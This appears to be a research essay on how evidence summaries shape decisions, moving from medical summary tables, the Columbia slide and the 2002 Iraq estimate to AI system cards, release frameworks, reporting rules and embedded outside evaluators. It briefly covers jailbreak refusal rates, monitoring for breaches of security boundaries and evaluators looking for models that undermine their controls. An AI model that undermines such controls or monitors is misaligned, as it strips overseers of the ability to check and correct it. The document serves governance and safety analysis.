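In *Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval*, Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) tested a Summary of Findings table on 33 Cochrane staff. All of them had a full review of compression stockings and blood clots, but only 15 had a version with the table.

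| Task | Correct with table | Correct without table |
|---|---|---|
| Find the risk of a clot without stockings | 14 of 15 | 8 of 18 |
| Find the risk of a clot with stockings | 13 of 15 | 2 of 18 |

Participants took an average of 90 seconds to find the first answer with the table and four minutes without it. Although they worked for the organisation that publishes the reviews, 16 of the 18 without the table failed to find a basic result. The table made no statistically significant difference on two other questions, about the most important outcomes and the authors' confidence in the results.

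An earlier version of the table gave the effect as a difference, such as "9 fewer per 1,000". At a workshop with 72 participants, most people found the results accessible, but many gave the wrong answer when asked to work out the risk with treatment. Rosenbaum's team replaced the difference with the risk in each group. If they had asked only whether people liked the table, they might have kept the confusing column.

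Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, found five randomised trials of summary formats, including Rosenbaum's two. The largest trial tested an old and a new summary table on 284 health professionals, researchers and guideline writers. On two of its seven questions, the share of correct answers was more than 60 percentage points higher with the new table, but there was little or no difference on the other five.

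Two trials found no significant gain in understanding. In one, patients and doctors much preferred an infographic to a plain-language text but learned no more from it. The other, *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2013), tested three formats on health professionals drawing up national guidelines at a workshop in Kenya. Those given a summary table did slightly worse than those given only the full review, although the difference could be due to chance. Participants had received the material a month before the workshop, so saving a few minutes may have mattered less to them.

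Of these readers, the Kenyan participants were most like a release committee, because they were about to make recommendations together. A summary table may help a committee less than it helps a buyer who has only ten minutes.

Understanding a result better doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* describes a study in which a policy brief helped people without an opinion form one, while people who already had an opinion about the evidence kept it. An executive who has been planning a launch for six months is likely to be in the second group.

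### AI models as readers

Many people now have an AI model read long documents for them, and they may well do the same with system cards. This avoids the problem of human fatigue, but the model may still rely too heavily on the summary.

Yun and colleagues gave the abstracts from the 2014 experiment to 22 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. On average, spin raised the models' rating of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points out of 10, nearly five times the increase among clinicians. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians.

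The models correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. But even the models that were good at recognising spin gave inflated ratings when asked only about the treatment.

The researchers then tried different prompts.

| Prompt | Increase in rated benefit due to spin |
|---|---|
| Rate the treatment | 3.38 |
| Rate it, with the model's own earlier answer on whether the abstract has spin | 2.59 |
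| Rate it, with the correct answer on whether the abstract has spin | 1.94 |
| Check for spin first, then rate the treatment | 1.14 |

Asking models to check for spin in the same prompt that asked for a rating removed about two-thirds of spin's effect on the ratings. In one example, GPT-4o Mini rated a screening method 7 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after reading the neutral one. When it had to look for spin first, it gave ratings of 4 and 2.

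That example also shows that the effect does not come only from tone. The spun abstract gave a favourable comparison from one group of patients, while the neutral one gave the overall result, which showed no significant difference. The model was responding partly to the selection of evidence, and paying closer attention to the wording would not have supplied the missing figures.

The models also seemed to pass spin on. Yun's team had them rewrite the abstracts for a ten-year-old, then asked three models to rate the treatments using only those versions. The ratings were between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the original abstract was spun than when it was neutral. No people rated the treatments from these summaries, so the effect on a human reader could be much smaller, as it was with the original abstracts.

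A second experiment used 150 abstracts from other branches of medicine and found a smaller effect of 1.99 points. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, and it may have left in some of the spin. Checking for spin first helped less than before, and giving the models their own earlier answers didn't help at all.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* compares several GPT models and prompts on cancer trials, but a model can detect spin and still be swayed by it. No one appears to have repeated Yun's rating test on current models.

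The models in these experiments also saw only an abstract. A procurement officer can give an assistant the whole system card and ask it to compare each claim in the summary with the results further back. That should help, since figures missing from the summary are often elsewhere in the document, but Yun's team tested a different task. Asking only "Is this model safe?" is closer to the condition in the first row of the table.

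### The Columbia briefing

In each of these experiments, participants read one document and gave an opinion that had no consequences. Official inquiries have also traced how warnings weakened before they reached people making high-stakes decisions.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers estimated the damage using a computer model based on tests with much smaller pieces of foam. On January 24, they presented slides to the manager of a technical support group, who then gave a spoken summary to the managers in charge of the mission. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

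One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the computer model had tended to overestimate damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The foam strike was far outside the range of the tests, but this appeared in the last two lines, in the lower levels of a nested list. The piece that hit the wing had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test, so the evidence behind the reassuring title hardly applied.

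The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the slide in its August 2003 report and printed an analysis of it by Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of information. The board wrote that a slide's layout can easily misrepresent how important a piece of information is. It thought a senior manager could have read this one without realising that lives were at stake. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

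The board did not establish that PowerPoint caused the disaster, though some commentators have blamed it. The mission's senior managers heard a spoken summary, so the position of a line on a slide could have affected them only indirectly. Two days before the briefing, the head of the management team had cancelled a request for images of the shuttle in orbit. The slide was also about tiles, whereas the board found that the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

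The board's account is good evidence that the engineers' doubts weakened as their findings moved up the organisation, but much weaker evidence that a better slide would have saved the crew.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002, as Congress was deciding whether to authorise a war. The estimate was more than 90 pages long. Within days, the agencies published a much shorter version, known as the white paper.

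The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the classified estimate with the white paper in its July 2004 report. The estimate often introduced its conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess". The white paper dropped many of these phrases, which made opinions read like facts. It also left out the estimate's caveat that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's stockpile of chemical weapons.

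The white paper also made disagreement harder to see. The State Department's intelligence bureau had objected that the evidence did not show Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Experts at the Department of Energy doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The white paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but didn't name their agencies, so readers couldn't tell that the doubters included the department with the most expertise in the subject. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

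A presidential commission on the intelligence failures reported in 2005 that the president's daily briefings were, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. It criticised their "attention-grabbing headlines" and the repetition that made a few sources look like many.

Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, but few seem to have read it in full. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. Some critics of the war infer that more senators would have voted against it if they had read the rest. Neither inquiry showed this, and many senators had political and strategic reasons for their votes that had little to do with the estimate's footnotes.

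The full estimate was also wrong. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. A senator who read all 90 pages would have found the objections, but most of the document matched the summary.

An AI release committee could be misled if it checks a system card's summary only against the chapters it summarizes, because the same staff usually write both. For a close decision, a committee member would have to read some of the raw test transcripts and see whether they would draw the same conclusion.

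## Whether decision rules and outside review matter more than layout

Reading raw transcripts helps a committee only if its members know which findings would stop a release. A sceptic could therefore argue that the order and wording of results should hardly matter if the report includes them all and the company has decided in advance which results lead to which action.

In the invented cyberattack tests, the developer called a capability "high" if any run got past 30 of the 40 steps, and the best run reached 31. The label applies whether the committee reads the favourable summary or the alarming one. If the developer had also promised not to release any model with that label to the public, the committee would have no release decision left to make.

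A decision rule protects against the effects of presentation only in cases its writers foresaw. Suppose the testers gave the model a hint at step 29 of that run. The rule doesn't cover hints, so the committee has to decide whether the run counts, and a hint reported in a footnote may get less attention than one reported in the opening paragraph.

### From test results to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mixes fixed rules with judgment. Before release, staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. They then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report with the results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. A Safeguards Report covers how harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

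| Stage | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Scores that suggest a threshold | Whether the test was sound |
| Capability level | Definitions of High and Critical | Whether all the evidence together meets the definition |
| Safeguards | High requires them before release, Critical during development too | Whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Release | The chief executive or a delegate decides | Whether to accept the group's advice |

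A high score alone doesn't determine a model's capability level. OpenAI calls the choice of level a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and its advisory group can ask for deeper tests before making that judgment. The group can't block a release. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, although the board may reverse the leaders' decision.

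OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because a promise to make filters good enough doesn't bind the company until it defines "good enough".

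Anthropic leaves even more to argument. Its risk reports must weigh benefits against risks, and no test score can settle that comparison. The decision to release a model between two reports also depends partly on an assessment written before the model existed. The wording of an update, such as the statement in the Opus 5.5 card that the risk "remains" low, therefore matters a good deal.

### When tests can't rule a capability out

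Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. The committee can release the model without extra safeguards if its rule requires them only when evaluators have shown that the model reached the threshold, but it must add them if its rule requires them whenever evaluators can't rule that out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic took a similar precaution with biological weapons. A company that commits to one of the two questions in advance removes a framing effect, because the chair can no longer change the outcome by rephrasing the question.

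This kind of default can have consequences. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026, before it had confirmed the Critical rating. The company also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work covered.

OpenAI's response was still milder than its framework's wording. The 2025 text requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only a slowdown. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but on August 18 it still described the revision as future work.

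OpenAI was still working out the standard while preparing to release a model that would have to meet it. It could reply that it hadn't yet confirmed the rating, and that its new security controls were the safeguards the framework required.

The capability evidence shows why companies want room for judgment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser, and the model produced an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer. A rule based only on the perfect score would have led to the same rating, but on much weaker evidence.

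Relying on judgment seems harder to justify for the safeguards. OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the announcement doesn't give one for this test, so readers can't tell whether Astra's result was good enough. Other filters and monitors may catch some of the 8.5% that got through.

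OpenAI has a much tighter rule for its research environment. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An ambiguous alert should therefore lead to a pause. A similar release rule could say that any successful attack on the filters blocks the launch until an outside team has tested the repair.

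Even a tight rule needs people to apply it. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and notes that the company disputes this.

### What STREAM asks developers to put in writing

Outsiders can check whether a company followed its rules only if it publishes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard from August 2025, includes disclosure of these rules in its 28-item checklist. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests but think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, so the examples below use the invented cyberattack case.

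| STREAM asks for | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Results that would rule the capability in or out | In if any run passes 30 steps, out if none passes 10 |
| Conditions that would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them beforehand | "We would not have rated the capability high if every run had stopped by step 30. We set this limit before testing." |
| Predictions about near-term performance | "We expect the next model to finish all 40 steps" |
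| Time allowed for interpreting the results before release | "Nine working days" |
| Notable disagreements about interpretation | "One of five reviewers would have excluded the best run because of the hint" |

The limits in the first row leave a gap. A best run of 20 steps would have neither ruled the capability in nor ruled it out, and the committee would have had to order more tests or use its judgment. Publishing the limits at least lets readers see when a result falls in the gap.

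A falsification condition makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. Without one, a developer whose model reaches step 31 can decide afterwards that only the average matters. Knowing how long a team had to interpret the results helps readers judge how much confidence its verdict deserves, since a team with two days may miss things that a team with three weeks would find.

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against the checklist: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three missed the same seven criteria. Among other things, they lacked sample test questions, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a concrete statement of what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

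Anthropic had published a threshold for each test but had not explained how it would combine the results, so a reader couldn't tell what the company would conclude if a model passed three thresholds and failed three. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but used them internally.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so these gaps don't show that the companies ignored it. The reviewers had helped write the standard, and some of their scoring was subjective, although they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They chose companies that were already fairly open, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse. Their impression was that reporting was becoming more detailed.

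Reed's team suggests that developers publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would mean a model was substantially riskier than expected. The team does not want to force companies into rigid rules while the science is young, so a developer could change its mind later, but it would have to do so in public.

STREAM offers little protection against a badly arranged report, because its checklist covers whether a report contains each item but not where it appears. A developer could record its reviewers' disagreement on page 190, leave it out of the summary and still get credit for reporting it.

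### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Some of these disclosures are also legal or quasi-legal duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the risks, gives the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explains how the company decided to go ahead. It must also include any available reports from independent outside evaluators.

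The code has an unusual protection against selective reporting. For each relevant evaluation, the developer has to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't pick only the most flattering transcripts.

If a model helped with 4 attack requests out of 200, though, a random sample of five transcripts would have about a 90% chance of including none of those four. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but someone there first has to suspect that five are not enough.

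The public may see much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive material.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were and what else they did to follow their own safety frameworks. They can put all this in a system card.

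Neither the code nor California's SB 53 fixes the order of findings or requires an executive summary to include unfavourable results. SB 53's closest provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could cover a summary that contradicts the evidence, but it probably wouldn't cover a launch post that omits how often a model refuses ordinary malicious requests, since most such requests fall well short of catastrophe.

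The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators adds another set of labels, three numbered tiers. Its definition of Tier 3 for cyberattacks is almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, but "Tier 3" sounds much calmer. Severe harm also starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the regulatory framework, but at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the Preparedness Framework.

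### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can give readers an account that the developer didn't write. Until recently, they often tested an almost finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

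In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR had less control over its Opus 5.5 summary, which Anthropic could edit.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests and will take no payment. Transluce controls what it writes, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.

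Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap because those models may be the company's most capable. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, but buyers and journalists won't, so only the committee can compare the outside account with the one from OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This is reasonable for a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy. But a hospital that chooses a model during the delay has to rely on the developer's account. Security researchers have long dealt with this by giving software companies a fixed deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed.

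NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged "employee level" access, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

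The assessors have at least kept the right to describe the restrictions on their work. Transluce will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) states that Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, can explain the conditions and limits of its work. Its team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. If the team finds none, readers will need to know which records it saw to judge how much that result means.

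OpenAI says outside assessment helps protect against "self-confirmation". That is plausible, but Transluce's access was due to begin only in early December, so there is no evidence yet that its work changes release decisions.

### Remedies for biased reading

Asking readers to weigh a report fairly may not help, whoever wrote it. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 on students with strong views about the death penalty. The students read one study suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Those told to be as objective as a judge or juror still found the study that supported their view more convincing, and their views became more extreme.

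Another group had to ask at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way, and this largely removed the bias. A release committee could do the same with a favourable result by asking whether anyone would have dismissed the evaluation as too artificial if the model had failed it.

Considering the opposite also weakens anchoring. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a price that was either too high or too low. Experts who first gave reasons the price might be wrong were less influenced by it, though it still had some effect.

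Asking for more reasons to doubt a verdict is not always better. In a 2002 experiment on hindsight by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that there weren't many. A chair would do better to ask each member for two reasons.

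Accountability works best when readers know about it in advance. Philip Tetlock (1983) gave people evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this, but telling them afterward didn't help. An executive who learns on the morning of the meeting that the board wants written reasons has probably already formed a view.

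Who asks for the reasons also matters. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people don't know what their audience believes, and that people who do know tend to shift towards their audience's view. OpenAI's advisory group answers to leaders who appoint its members and have commercial reasons to release models. Its members might think more openly if they also had to defend their advice to an outside evaluator whose opinion they couldn't guess.

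A second summary would instead change what people read. No one seems to have tested this in an experiment on AI release decisions. The nearest evidence comes from business research on devil's advocacy, in which decision-makers receive an expert's recommendation along with a critique of it. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that this generally led to better decisions than the expert's advice alone.

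The second summary would help most if the team writing it worked from the raw results without seeing the first one. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of leaving out an important finding. If their mistakes are independent, both will leave it out only 4% of the time. If both teams work for the developer and share its assumptions, the figure could be close to 20%, and the committee may take their agreement as confirmation.
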